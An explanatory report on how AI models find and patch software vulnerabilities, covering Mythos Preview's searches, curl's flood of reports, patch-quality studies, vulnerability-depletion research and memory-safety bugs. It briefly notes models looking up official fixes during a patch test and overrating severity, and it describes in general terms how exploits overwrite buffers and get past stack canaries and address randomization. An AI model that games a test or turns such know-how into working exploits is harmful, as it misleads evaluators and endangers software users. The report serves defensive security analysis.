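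Google is now trying to reduce the work of fixing bugs. Kilian and Ingram (*From Finding to Fixing*, 2026) announced that OSS-Fuzz would attach AI-written patches to its reports of memory-safety bugs in C and C++ programs. Google engineers would review the patches during the trial.

### Which crashes matter for security

OSS-Fuzz flagged only 21% of the bugs in Keller and colleagues' study as security-related. It bases that label on the type of crash, and nobody tried to write exploits for the bugs, so the total of 13,000 vulnerabilities doesn't show how many could be exploited.

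The label can also understate a bug's severity. About a quarter of the syzbot bugs in Bai and colleagues' data looked harmless at first because they appeared as warnings or hangs. For about one in nine of these, the fix changed code that matters for memory safety. In one case, syzbot reported only a warning in the kernel's networking code, but the cause was a bounds check that used the wrong buffer.

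Fuzzers find a different mix of bugs from those published as vulnerabilities. Keller and colleagues compared the two within each project and found that only 9.2% of the fuzzers' bugs were of a type that the same project had also published as a vulnerability. Part of the gap exists because people rarely add the vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz finds to the public catalog, as Ding and Le Goues found. But the published vulnerabilities also included faulty access control and mishandled passwords, which seldom cause a crash that a fuzzer would detect.

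## What language models found in software already fuzzed

A fuzzer's only information about a program is how the program behaves on the inputs tried. A language model can also read the source code, find an assumption that nothing enforces, and write an input that breaks it. Running one on programs that OSS-Fuzz has tested for years therefore gives a second, fairly independent indication of how many bugs remain in them.

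### Anthropic's search

In a search reported in April 2026, Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection, and gave Claude Mythos Preview a short prompt to find a security vulnerability. Each agent, a copy of the model that could run commands, read the code until it found a possible vulnerability. It then ran the program to confirm the vulnerability or rule it out, adding debugging code where that helped. Finally, it reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a bug, with an input that reproduced it.

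Hundreds of agents with the same prompt would tend to find the same few bugs, so the researchers assigned each agent a different file. The model first scored every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants would score 1, and one that parses data from the internet would score 5. The agents started with the highest-scoring files. At the end, another agent judged whether each reported bug was real and interesting, which removed valid but trivial ones.

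The researchers concentrated on memory-safety bugs, partly because AddressSanitizer can confirm them. Fuzzing relies on the same tool to recognize errors, so the search is not entirely independent of it.

The researchers ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects. They graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next. Two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at level 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5, all in fully patched programs.

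Mythos Preview thus crashed the code at about one entry point in twelve on a single attempt. Some of these crashes may share a cause, and many would be useless to an attacker. Even so, many bugs clearly remained in these projects, although fuzzers were finding new ones at a low rate. Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as its predecessors, and ten at the top level, where they had caused none. Its ability to exploit bugs therefore improved more than its ability to find them.

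The search of OpenBSD took about 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000. It produced several dozen findings, at a few hundred dollars each, including the TCP bug from 1998. The run that found that bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Human experts then checked 198 of the model's reports. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases, and a rating within one level in 98%. Later checks were less favorable, and showed that the model is much better at finding real bugs than at judging how much they matter. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by May reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical. About three months later, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) compared severity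 ratings for findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

### Do later searches find the same bugs?

If a program has few bugs left, successive searches should mostly find the same ones. Biologists use this idea to count fish in a lake. Suppose one search finds a bugs, a second, independent search finds b, and m bugs are in both lists. The first search had then already found a fraction m/b of the second search's bugs. If the program has N bugs in total, the first search found a fraction a/N of them, and because the searches are independent, the two fractions should be about equal. So

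N ≈ ab/m.

If two searches find 20 bugs each and 10 of them are the same, the estimated total is 40 bugs, but if only one is the same, the estimate is 400. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same easy bugs.

None of the companies searching for bugs with AI has published how much its finds overlap with another's. Maintainers also fix many bugs from one search before the next begins, so later searchers cannot find them. The record does show whether later searches found any bugs.

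OpenSSL announced four vulnerabilities in the fall of 2025, and the startup AISLE had found three of them with its AI system. On January 27, 2026, OpenSSL announced 12 more, and AISLE had found all of them, according to its post *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*. Three of the bugs dated from 1998 to 2000. An outside researcher independently reported one of the 12 bugs, 33 days after AISLE did. Anthropic's models later found another OpenSSL vulnerability, a use after free in the code for PKCS#7, a format for signed messages. The January batch had already included bugs in PKCS#7 code.

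Even more groups have used language models to search FFmpeg for bugs. Google's AI agent Big Sleep reported a series of bugs in 2025. Early in 2026, Mythos Preview found the H.264 bug and several others in a search that cost about $10,000. In June, the startup depthfirst reported 21 more, the oldest from 2003, each with an input that reproduced it. The $1,000 in the title of The Next Web's *An AI agent found 21 zero-days in FFmpeg for $1,000* covers computing for that run but not the work of building the agent. AISLE then found 21 security issues in late July and seven more in August, one of them 19 years old. The August bugs were mostly in rarely used code for streaming and packaging video.

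Better models also find more vulnerabilities in code that weaker ones have already searched. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

There is some evidence that vulnerability reports overlap with each other and with earlier fixes. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic lowered its count of reported vulnerabilities in November 2026 because many were duplicates of its other findings. Garrity found 18 bugs that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. In the slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file transfer program curl, noted that his project receives duplicates because several people run the same tools.

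Searchers with the same tools therefore seem to find many of the same bugs, while a different tool or a better model keeps finding new ones. A defender who runs today's best public model can probably remove many of the bugs an attacker with that model would find. Predicting what next year's model will find is much harder, and these searches give no upper limit on the number of bugs left.

### What curl's maintainers experienced

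Curl runs on billions of devices, and its developers have fuzzed it for years. Their unusually open records cover the searches and the work that followed.

In January 2026 the project ended its bug bounty, which had paid more than $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities since 2019. About a fifth of the reports in 2025 were worthless AI-generated text, and only 5% described real vulnerabilities. Soon afterwards, both the quality and the number of reports rose sharply. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in May, Stenberg wrote that more than one report was arriving each day, twice the 2025 rate, and that the reports were better than ever.

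Stenberg has published the results of several searches in *Scrutinize our assessments*, earlier blog posts, his weekly email of June 12, 2026, and *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Time | Searcher | Reported | What curl's team concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 months to May 2026 | Mainly AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security | Several hundred problems | 200–300 fixes, probably including a dozen or more vulnerabilities |
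| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 5 vulnerabilities and about 20 other bugs | 1 vulnerability, of low severity |
| June 2026 | A Trail of Bits engineer working with OpenAI | 22 issues | 1 vulnerability confirmed by June 12 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 1 vulnerability | 1 vulnerability, of high severity |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 vulnerabilities and 23 other bugs | 5 vulnerabilities, all of low severity; 36 of the other 40 were ordinary bugs |

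After the May scan, Stenberg thought that new bugs were slowly getting harder to find and that the excitement about Mythos had been mostly marketing. He was right that a model will find less after several others have searched. But in September an Anthropic researcher reported one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time, a use-after-free bug that a malicious server could trigger while a user was uploading a file. In principle, it could let the server run code on the user's machine, though Stenberg considered a successful attack extremely difficult and a crash much more likely. The team shortened its release cycle by two weeks and planned to fix 22 vulnerabilities in the October release, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026). By November it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as the bounty had paid for in more than six years.

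Stenberg also observed that AI tools tend to find problems that no user ever ran into, as the theory of debugging predicts for a program that billions of devices use. He concluded that many of these bugs matter less, and he has become stricter about which ones he calls vulnerabilities.

Whether he is right depends on who controls the conditions that trigger the bug. Many of the newly reported bugs require a strange combination of curl's options. The programmer who builds curl into an application chooses those options, so a hostile server usually cannot trigger these bugs. The September bug, however, required strange behavior from the server, which an attacker can produce.

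### Why fixing now limits the loop

The theory of debugging assumed that programmers fix each bug as soon as a test triggers it. This was roughly true of OSS-Fuzz, where a typical fix came two days after the report, because finding bugs took longer than fixing them. Once reports arrive faster than maintainers can handle them, the number of bugs removed depends on the maintainers' working hours, and further searching only adds to the backlog.

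By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open source projects. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real, including duplicates and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic had reported 5,087 candidates to 680 projects and knew of 629 that maintainers had patched.

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes a count of 1,596 reported vulnerabilities in 281 projects as of May 22. Anthropic therefore reported about 21 vulnerabilities a day over the next five months. Even if all 629 patches came in that period, maintainers fixed fewer than four a day. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, since many reports were recent and some maintainers fix bugs without saying so.

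Reading the reports takes much of the time. Stenberg's slides quote Contrast Security on an AI scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, an engineer's first look at them would cost $128,000. Reports to the emulator project QEMU rose sharply from about March. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, described one person filing 120 plausible issues within minutes. One report was nearly 4,000 words long, and it would probably take a specialist to decide whether the problem was serious.

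Maintainers disagree about which step is slowest. Stenberg's slides list hours to days for assessing a report, and the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. A maintainer of the networking library Netty said that fixing is the hard part, which depends on maintainers' limited time. The same few people do both jobs, so the backlog grows in either case.

Curl's team stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July so that its members could rest. Since October 26 it has handled low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, hoping that more people will help. Stenberg acknowledged that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the vulnerabilities.

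GitHub and Microsoft tried verifying bugs and preparing fixes before contacting maintainers. Their pilot turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked reports for six open source projects, according to Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026). The findings came from MDASH, which Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes as a security system that combines several models. GitHub's staff removed duplicates, then seven Microsoft researchers reproduced the problems and worked out fixes, spending about two days on each project. By November 15 the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99, and 14 of those fixes had reached a release, according to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a news report by Taiwan's 商傳媒.

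That means 56% were fixed, compared with about 12% of Anthropic's reports. The six projects had all received money from a GitHub security fund, and each had about 17 reports to handle, so they were probably better prepared than most. The pilot is still the best sign so far that maintainers can keep up when someone else filters the findings. But it relied on adding skilled people, and hundreds of projects would need a great many of them.

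### Machine-written patches

Models could relieve the shortage if they wrote reliable fixes. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested whether they do on six serious vulnerabilities, including ones in Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. One of the researchers told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that all six were recent so that the models could not have memorized the fixes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 produced 6,480 patches, and the researchers excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked up the official fix.

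Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0% fixed the vulnerability without side effects. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed how the program behaves, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% failed to fix it, added a new vulnerability, or both. According to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, most of these failures simply left a way to attack the program, and about 4.5% of all patches introduced a new vulnerability. The models produced clean fixes 31% of the time when they received only correct information about the problem and 15% of the time when they were misled about its cause.

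More than a third of the successful patches were also fragile. In one program, a dangerous function evaluated text supplied by users. Both models often blocked particular characters from reaching it instead of replacing it with a restricted function, which was the proper fix. Such a patch passes a test that repeats the known attack, but an attacker who varies the input may get through. Ordinary debugging has the same weakness, because the programmer removes the failure that the test showed but not its cause.

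A patch attempt cost only $2 to $3, so generating several is easy. Finding out which of them works costs more, because it requires someone who understands the code. The study probably understates what models can do on typical bugs, because the researchers chose vulnerabilities whose fixes involved several files or functions and mostly used default settings. Both models are also no longer the newest, and Anthropic was offering Opus 5.5 by October. Five of the 12 fixes in OpenSSL's January release used patches that AISLE's system had proposed and people at both organizations had reviewed. Stenberg found that some of the patches in the November reports were almost exactly right, but that most problems still needed a person to work out the fix.

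### Who gains

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain in the end. They cite the precedent of fuzzing, which also helped attackers at first but is now mainly a defensive tool. Developers can run the models on new code before releasing it, which attackers cannot do. AISLE did this for OpenSSL in 2025, and its system caught several bugs before they reached a release. AISLE also argued that fixes in shared libraries protect all the software that builds on them, and that fixing bugs is easier to scale than finding them.

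The experience of volunteer projects in 2026 contradicts that last point, but organizations that fix their own code have done much better. Mozilla made 271 fixes, and Anthropic reported that its customers had used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities within three weeks.

Attackers may gain in the meantime because it takes time to protect users after a bug is found. Carlini and colleagues thought attackers could have the short-term advantage if AI companies release such models carelessly. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the bug was. Working out an attack from a fix used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, but Carlini's team reported that Mythos Preview does it much faster and without help. This puts users who have not yet installed the update at greater risk. Stenberg has seen people run models on each newly published curl fix to look for similar mistakes nearby.

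Cheap models are also becoming useful for finding vulnerabilities. AISLE reported that, in a test on 95 known vulnerabilities, small models found more than five times as many as conventional scanners did. It concluded that attackers have this ability too. AISLE and Anthropic both sell security tools, so they have a reason to emphasize both the threat and how well their tools counter it.

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. In August it let business customers scan their own code with the stronger Claude Mythos 5, without direct access to the model, and set aside $35 million in credits for securing open source software (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

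In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the outcome depends heavily on how many bugs the defender can fix. In the version with a million bugs, an attacker who finds 1,000 has none left to exploit, because the defender has found them all. If the defender can fix only 10,000 bugs, however many it finds, the attacker keeps about 990 of the 1,000. With limited fixing, search no longer reaches a speed at which further gains favor the defender, and the attacker's share keeps growing as the tools improve.

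## Field records: do vulnerabilities run out?

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders can win by finding and fixing a program's vulnerabilities until they run out. Public databases have recorded vulnerabilities since the 1990s, so researchers can check whether real programs are heading toward that point. If fixing vulnerabilities leaves fewer to find, people should report fewer new ones in a given version of a program as that version ages.

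### Rescorla's doubts

In 2004 Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for this decline in ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. He used a standard reliability growth model, Goel–Okumoto, which treats all the vulnerabilities in a program as equally easy to find. If a program starts with N vulnerabilities and researchers find each one at the rate b, then after time t they find new ones at the rate

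N × b × exp(−bt).

A clear decline would have let him estimate N. A flat rate would mean that the stock is so large that fixes hardly matter.

He first examined four products: Windows NT 4.0, with 111 vulnerabilities, Solaris 2.5.1, with 106, Red Hat Linux 7.0, with 51, and FreeBSD 4.0, with 39. None showed a reliable decline, and the Windows reports were so irregular that he could not fit the curve. He then grouped 1,391 vulnerabilities by the release year of the earliest version that ICAT listed as affected. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

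A slow decline like k/t would be hard to detect with so few reports per group. Seven of Rescorla's eight fitted lines sloped downward, although the groups overlap and the end of the data exaggerates some slopes. He claimed only that he could not rule out a constant rate.

To make the case for fixing as strong as possible, he also fitted the curve to all the vulnerabilities together. This exaggerates the decline, because a program released in 2000 could not have had a five-year-old vulnerability by 2003. Even so, the estimated average time to discovery was 48.6 months, so half the vulnerabilities would still be undiscovered after about 2.8 years. (The paper gives 2.5 years in one place and about three and a half in another.) Severe vulnerabilities seemed to run out slightly more slowly than the rest.

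Rescorla concluded that publishing vulnerabilities might do more harm than good. Suppose a researcher finds one that nobody else knows about. Publishing it with a fix leads to attacks on everyone who is slow to install the fix, at a cost Cpub. If the researcher stays silent, nothing happens unless an attacker finds the same vulnerability, which has probability p. The attacker then uses it secretly, at a cost Cpriv, until somebody notices and the public attacks follow anyway. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if

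p × (Cpriv + Cpub) > Cpub.

If the public attacks cost 100 and the secret ones 20, p must be above 83% for publication to be the better choice. Without depletion, p is close to zero. Even with slow depletion, staying silent postpones the damage, which economists count as a benefit. The result depends heavily on slow patching. Rescorla acknowledged that automatic updates would make publication more attractive, and browsers and phones now commonly have them.

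### OpenBSD, dated by hand

In 2006, Ozment and Schechter replied with better data in *Milk or Wine*. Because ICAT often left out older versions of a program, which made old vulnerabilities look new, they built their own record for OpenBSD. Its developers had long made security a priority, so if it had shown no improvement, there would have been little hope for other systems.

They merged OpenBSD's security page with four public databases and got 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005. They dated each discovery to the report or the first attempted fix, whichever came first. They then searched older source code to find when each flaw had entered, and chose the earliest possible date when in doubt. They counted closely related flaws reported within a few days of each other as one.

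Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 (62%) were already in version 2.3, the first one studied. At least 61% of the code in the last version was unchanged since version 2.3, so old code probably accounted for most of the vulnerabilities because it made up most of the system. Half of the 87 took more than 2.6 years to be found, and counting any still undiscovered would raise that figure.

Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The decline became statistically significant by the end of the sixth year. Ozment's earlier analysis, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), was more optimistic, but he later added a note saying that depletion started later and was slower than he had estimated.

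Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability growth models, and only one, Musa's logarithmic model, fitted acceptably. In that model, the number of vulnerabilities found grows with the logarithm of time, much as in the k/t law. The expected rate fell from one report every 20 days to one every 42. If the curve continued, the rate would take about 14 more years to halve again.

They also estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old vulnerabilities, which would leave about 42. This estimate is uncertain because a logarithmic curve never levels off, so it gives no fixed total. For example, OpenBSD's TCP bug from 1998 was in the code for most of their study but doesn't appear in their data.

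In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox. In both programs, the number of vulnerabilities per line of code fell from release to release with few exceptions. Part of this decline comes from the method, because they could count only vulnerabilities found by 2020, and people had had only a year to find those in a release from 2019. In newly written code, the number per line varied without a clear trend. They concluded that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code.

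### How long vulnerabilities live

The number of reported vulnerabilities depends on how many people are looking for them. A vulnerability's age when somebody fixes it depends less on this, so *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) measured ages in 11 large open source projects.

Dating thousands of vulnerabilities by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers estimated when each one was introduced. They used the project's history to find when programmers had last edited the lines that each fix changed, then took a weighted average of those dates. They tested this method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin was already on record, and it overestimated the average lifetime of 1,248 days by 117 days. A single estimate could be off by years, so they used only averages over at least 20 vulnerabilities.

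| Project | Average lifetime of a vulnerability (years) |
|---|---|
| Chromium | 2.1 |
| FFmpeg | 3.0 |
| Firefox | 3.7 |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 |
| OpenSSL | 7.1 |
| PHP | 7.9 |
| tcpdump | 8.7 |

The average lifetime over all vulnerabilities was 1,501 days (4.1 years), almost the same as Rescorla's 48.6 months. Lifetimes closely followed an exponential distribution up to about 13 years, so a vulnerability has about a 22% chance of being found in the next year, whether it is one year old or ten.

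This is surprising if some bugs are much harder to find than others, as Adams's data suggest, because the easy ones should be found first and the remaining ones should last longer and longer. The projects may be too young to show the longest lifetimes, or new search methods may keep making old bugs easier to find. The 22% also applies only to vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found, not to those that are still hidden.

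The average age of the vulnerabilities fixed in a given year rose by about 43 days per year. It rose clearly in Chromium, Linux and the Apache web server, and less certainly in four other projects, while the remaining four had no particular trend. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought the more likely explanation was that programmers add vulnerabilities about as fast as they fix them while the code as a whole gets older. If programmers were instead adding few new vulnerabilities, leaving mostly old ones to fix, the distribution of ages would have changed shape, but it only stretched.

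But they found that vulnerable code was younger on average than the rest of the code, and that in some projects, including Chromium, the gap was growing. Very old parts of a program may therefore be slowly becoming safer.

Fuzzing had no visible effect on vulnerability lifetimes. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the average age of memory-related vulnerabilities in Linux to surge as fuzzers cleared out old ones, and then drop. Instead it kept rising gradually, much like the age of other vulnerabilities. Because few of the bugs that fuzzers find enter the public catalog, the data may miss much of fuzzing's benefit.

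### Do defenders find what attackers have?

A fix hurts an attacker only if it removes a vulnerability the attacker knows or would have found. The RAND Corporation studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, more than half of which were still unknown to the public. Its report, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), estimated that an exploit and its vulnerability survived for an average of 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter more than 9.5 years.

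They also estimated that after a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of a stockpile. CyberScoop reported their figures of 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. With an average life of 6.9 years and a constant risk, about 13% of the remaining vulnerabilities would become public each year, and 87% of the original set within 14 years. The difference probably arises because the collection kept growing, so many vulnerabilities had been at risk for only part of the period. The yearly risk to a single vulnerability may therefore be closer to 13% than to 5.7%. An attacker with ten zero-days would lose one about every 21 months at the lower rate and every nine months at the higher one.

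*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap, with an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. In both products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. This suggests that people often search the same code at the same time, perhaps with the same new tool. These percentages are not yearly rates, so they cannot be compared directly with RAND's. Rediscovery also stops once a vulnerability is fixed, whereas others can keep finding a secret one for years.

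Rescorla's argument depends on different people rarely finding the same vulnerability. When a critic objected on a mailing list that they often do, Rescorla agreed that the question was open and had received too little study. The rate of rediscovery also matters for governments. The US government, for example, has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose the vulnerabilities its agencies find. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted that if rediscovery is rare enough and vulnerabilities last long enough, that process would rarely favor disclosure.

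RAND could count only rediscoveries that became public. If two intelligence agencies hold the same vulnerability and neither uses it carelessly, the overlap does not show up in any of these figures.

### Supply or economics?

Attackers use only a small share of publicly known vulnerabilities. Jay Jacobs and colleagues (2020) examined about 76,000 vulnerabilities published between 2009 and 2018 and found signs of real attacks on about 5.5% of them. Published exploits are more common than exploits used in attacks. Shi and colleagues found 90 published exploits for OpenBSD's 263 vulnerabilities and 128 for Firefox's 1,630, but some of these may never have been used against a victim.

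If attackers ignore about 19 out of 20 known vulnerabilities, they can hardly be short of them. On this view, attacks are limited by a lack of money, skill and worthwhile targets, and removing more unknown vulnerabilities would change little. Ablon and Bogart's account partly supports this view, because attackers can use vulnerabilities that already have fixes against organizations that are slow to install updates, and need zero-days only against those that keep up. But supply matters for attacks on these better-defended targets. The RAND study found that buyers of zero-day exploits pay mainly for their value and scarcity, and much less for the labor of making them.

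The argument also assumes that attacks will stay as expensive as they were. In RAND's collection, turning a vulnerability into a working exploit took a specialist a median of 22 days, which is a lot of work to attack a small business. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost a few hundred dollars per finding, and its model could also write exploits. If attackers can do the same, many targets that were never worth attacking may become worthwhile, and the 5.5% would be a poor guide to the future.

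Defenders' time to install fixes was already shrinking before such models existed. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, measures the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack. It was 63 days in 2018–2019, 32 days in 2021–2022 and five days in 2023. Language models cannot explain most of that fall, since the models available then were poor at writing exploits. The average covers only vulnerabilities that attackers used. But a user who takes a month to update was already exposed to many of these attacks in 2023, and faster exploit writing increases that exposure.

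### What the records leave out

The number of vulnerabilities reported in a program depends on how hard people search as well as on how many exist. OpenSSL's developers found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities between Heartbleed in 2014 and the end of 2016, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020). Over the same period they tripled the number of code changes per month and made the code much simpler. The count had been low before Heartbleed because few people were looking, and it rose because more people were working on the program, even as the program improved.

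Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, saw a similar connection in fixes to the Mozilla browser project and the Tomcat web server. The number of fixes moved in proportion to the number of people making them, whereas each fix should have become harder to come by if vulnerabilities were running out. More recently, curl's number of confirmed vulnerabilities jumped in 2026, after AI searches began in earnest. A curve fitted to its reports up to 2024 would not have predicted the jump.

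The same problem weakens the evidence from OpenBSD. Ozment and Schechter had no data on how much time people spent searching or how skilled they were, so some of the decline may be due to researchers losing interest in old code. Results from other projects vary widely. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* reported no significant overall rise or fall in security bugs across projects, although individual projects often had strong upward or downward trends.

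Some discoveries never enter the records. Attackers keep theirs secret, and developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. OpenBSD's developers fixed many this way during an audit before the study period began. Of the 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities that Shi and colleagues collected, 136 had no entry in the main public catalog. Hassan and Zhou (2026) found that many open source vulnerabilities remain unreported, unfixed or undisclosed for long periods.

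New code, meanwhile, keeps adding vulnerabilities. In Ozment and Schechter's data, 53 of the 140 vulnerabilities entered the code after version 2.3. Version 2.4 had 33 reported vulnerabilities per million new or changed lines, compared with 8.6 in the original code. It added OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys, and people looking for flaws tend to target such code. Because each release brings new vulnerabilities, the total can stay level even while the old code improves. A project can also reduce its vulnerabilities without touching the old code if its new code has fewer, as Google did with memory-safety bugs in Android.

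## Memory-safety bugs: removing a class of error

Memory-safety bugs clearly show the gap between reliability and security, because the same stray write can be harmless in ordinary use and give an attacker control of the machine. Google changed its approach to these bugs from finding them to preventing them, and then published several years of results.

### From a stray write to loss of control

Suppose a program asks for 40 bytes of memory and then writes a 41st. Many systems allocate memory in multiples of 16 bytes, so the program has 48, and the extra byte lands in unused padding. Even without padding, the extra byte may overwrite a value the program no longer needs. The user sees nothing, or at worst an occasional crash that nobody can reproduce.

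An attacker can often choose how far the write goes, what it contains and what lies next to the buffer. The stack, an area of memory that holds functions' variables, usually also holds the address the processor returns to when a function finishes. If a write runs past the end of a variable and overwrites that address, the processor jumps to an address the attacker chose. Elsewhere in memory, attackers look for other useful data near the buffer, such as a pointer or a recorded size. FORCEDENTRY, for example, overwrote a page height.

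Carlini and colleagues described a 17-year-old bug in the kernel of FreeBSD, a free operating system. The bug was in the server for NFS, a protocol for sharing files over a network. To check who was connecting, the server copied part of the client's packet into a 128-byte buffer, starting 32 bytes in, which left room for 96 bytes. The only length check allowed up to 400 bytes, so an attacker could write 304 bytes past the end. Clients whose data fit in the 96 bytes would never have noticed anything wrong. Claude Mythos Preview found the bug and wrote an exploit that gave anyone on the internet complete control of the server.

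### The share at three vendors

Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) reported that about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company had fixed and given a CVE, a number in the main public catalog, were memory-safety bugs, and that the proportion had hardly changed in over a decade. The company's security team has triaged every reported vulnerability in its products since 2004, according to *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019).

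*Memory safety*, from Chromium, the open source project behind Chrome, covers 912 bugs of high or critical severity that had affected the stable version of the browser since 2015. Around 70% were memory-safety bugs, and half of those were use-after-free bugs. Google's figures for Android include code in every language, both its own and the open source code it takes from others.

| Software | What the count covers | Period | Memory-safety share |
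|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft products | Vulnerabilities fixed and given a CVE | Over a decade to 2019 | about 70% |
| Chrome | High and critical severity, stable version | 2015–2020 | about 70% |
| Chrome 156 | All security fixes in one release | October 2026 | 82% |
| Android | All vulnerabilities | 2019 | 76% |
| Android | All vulnerabilities | 2024 | 24% |
| Android | All vulnerabilities | 2025, nearly complete | below 20% |

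The figure for Chrome 156 comes from *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes* (Arghire, 2026), which lists 163 memory corruption bugs and 125 use-after-free bugs. One release is a small sample, and the method of searching for bugs has changed. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* reports that Google attributed 2026's surge in Chrome fixes to its use of AI. AI searches may find a disproportionate share of memory errors, because a sanitizer can confirm them automatically.

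### Why the earlier defenses fell short

Reviewers and analysis tools miss many memory errors because the mistake is often in how two pieces of code interact, and each piece looks correct by itself. Microsoft gave an example from its Edge browser, which correctly checked that a position lay inside a string, called a function that could change the string's length, and then copied data using the old position. In another Edge bug, the program took the address of a buffer that belonged to a JavaScript object and then converted a different value to an integer. The conversion could run more JavaScript, which could release the buffer while the program still held its address. Microsoft thought it nearly impossible to prove that this mistake would not happen again in a program as complex as a browser.

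Patching removes one bug at a time and leaves users exposed until they install the fix. Fuzzing finds bugs before attackers use them, but Google (2024), which built many of the tools, reported that teams need constant pressure to write harnesses and fix what the fuzzers find. Coverage is low as a result, and even heavily fuzzed code still contains vulnerabilities. A month later, Google (2024) announced that it was now focusing mainly on preventing new vulnerabilities.

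Mitigations leave the bug in place and make it harder to exploit. Three are common:

- A stack canary is a secret value between a function's variables and its return address. The program checks it before returning and stops if it has changed.
- Address randomization puts code and data in a different place each time the system starts, so an attacker does not know where to aim.
- Another rule makes memory either writable or executable, but never both, so an attacker cannot simply write new instructions and run them. Attackers respond by stringing together fragments of code that are already there.

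In the FreeBSD case, the vulnerable function had no stack canary because the compiler setting added canaries only to functions with character arrays, and the programmer had declared this buffer as an array of integers. FreeBSD also did not randomize the kernel's address. The exploit got around non-executable memory by reusing the kernel's own code.

Linux held up better. Mythos Preview found stray writes in its kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but the kernel's layered defenses kept the model from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans. The model did better when it was already logged in to the machine as a user. Anthropic reported nearly a dozen exploits in which it chained two to four vulnerabilities to gain full control, for instance using one to learn where the kernel was in memory and another to write there.

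Anthropic expects mitigations to lose much of their value if they only make an attack tedious, because models do tedious work quickly. It thinks hard barriers will last and counts address randomization among them, although its own Linux exploits used a second bug to get past address randomization.

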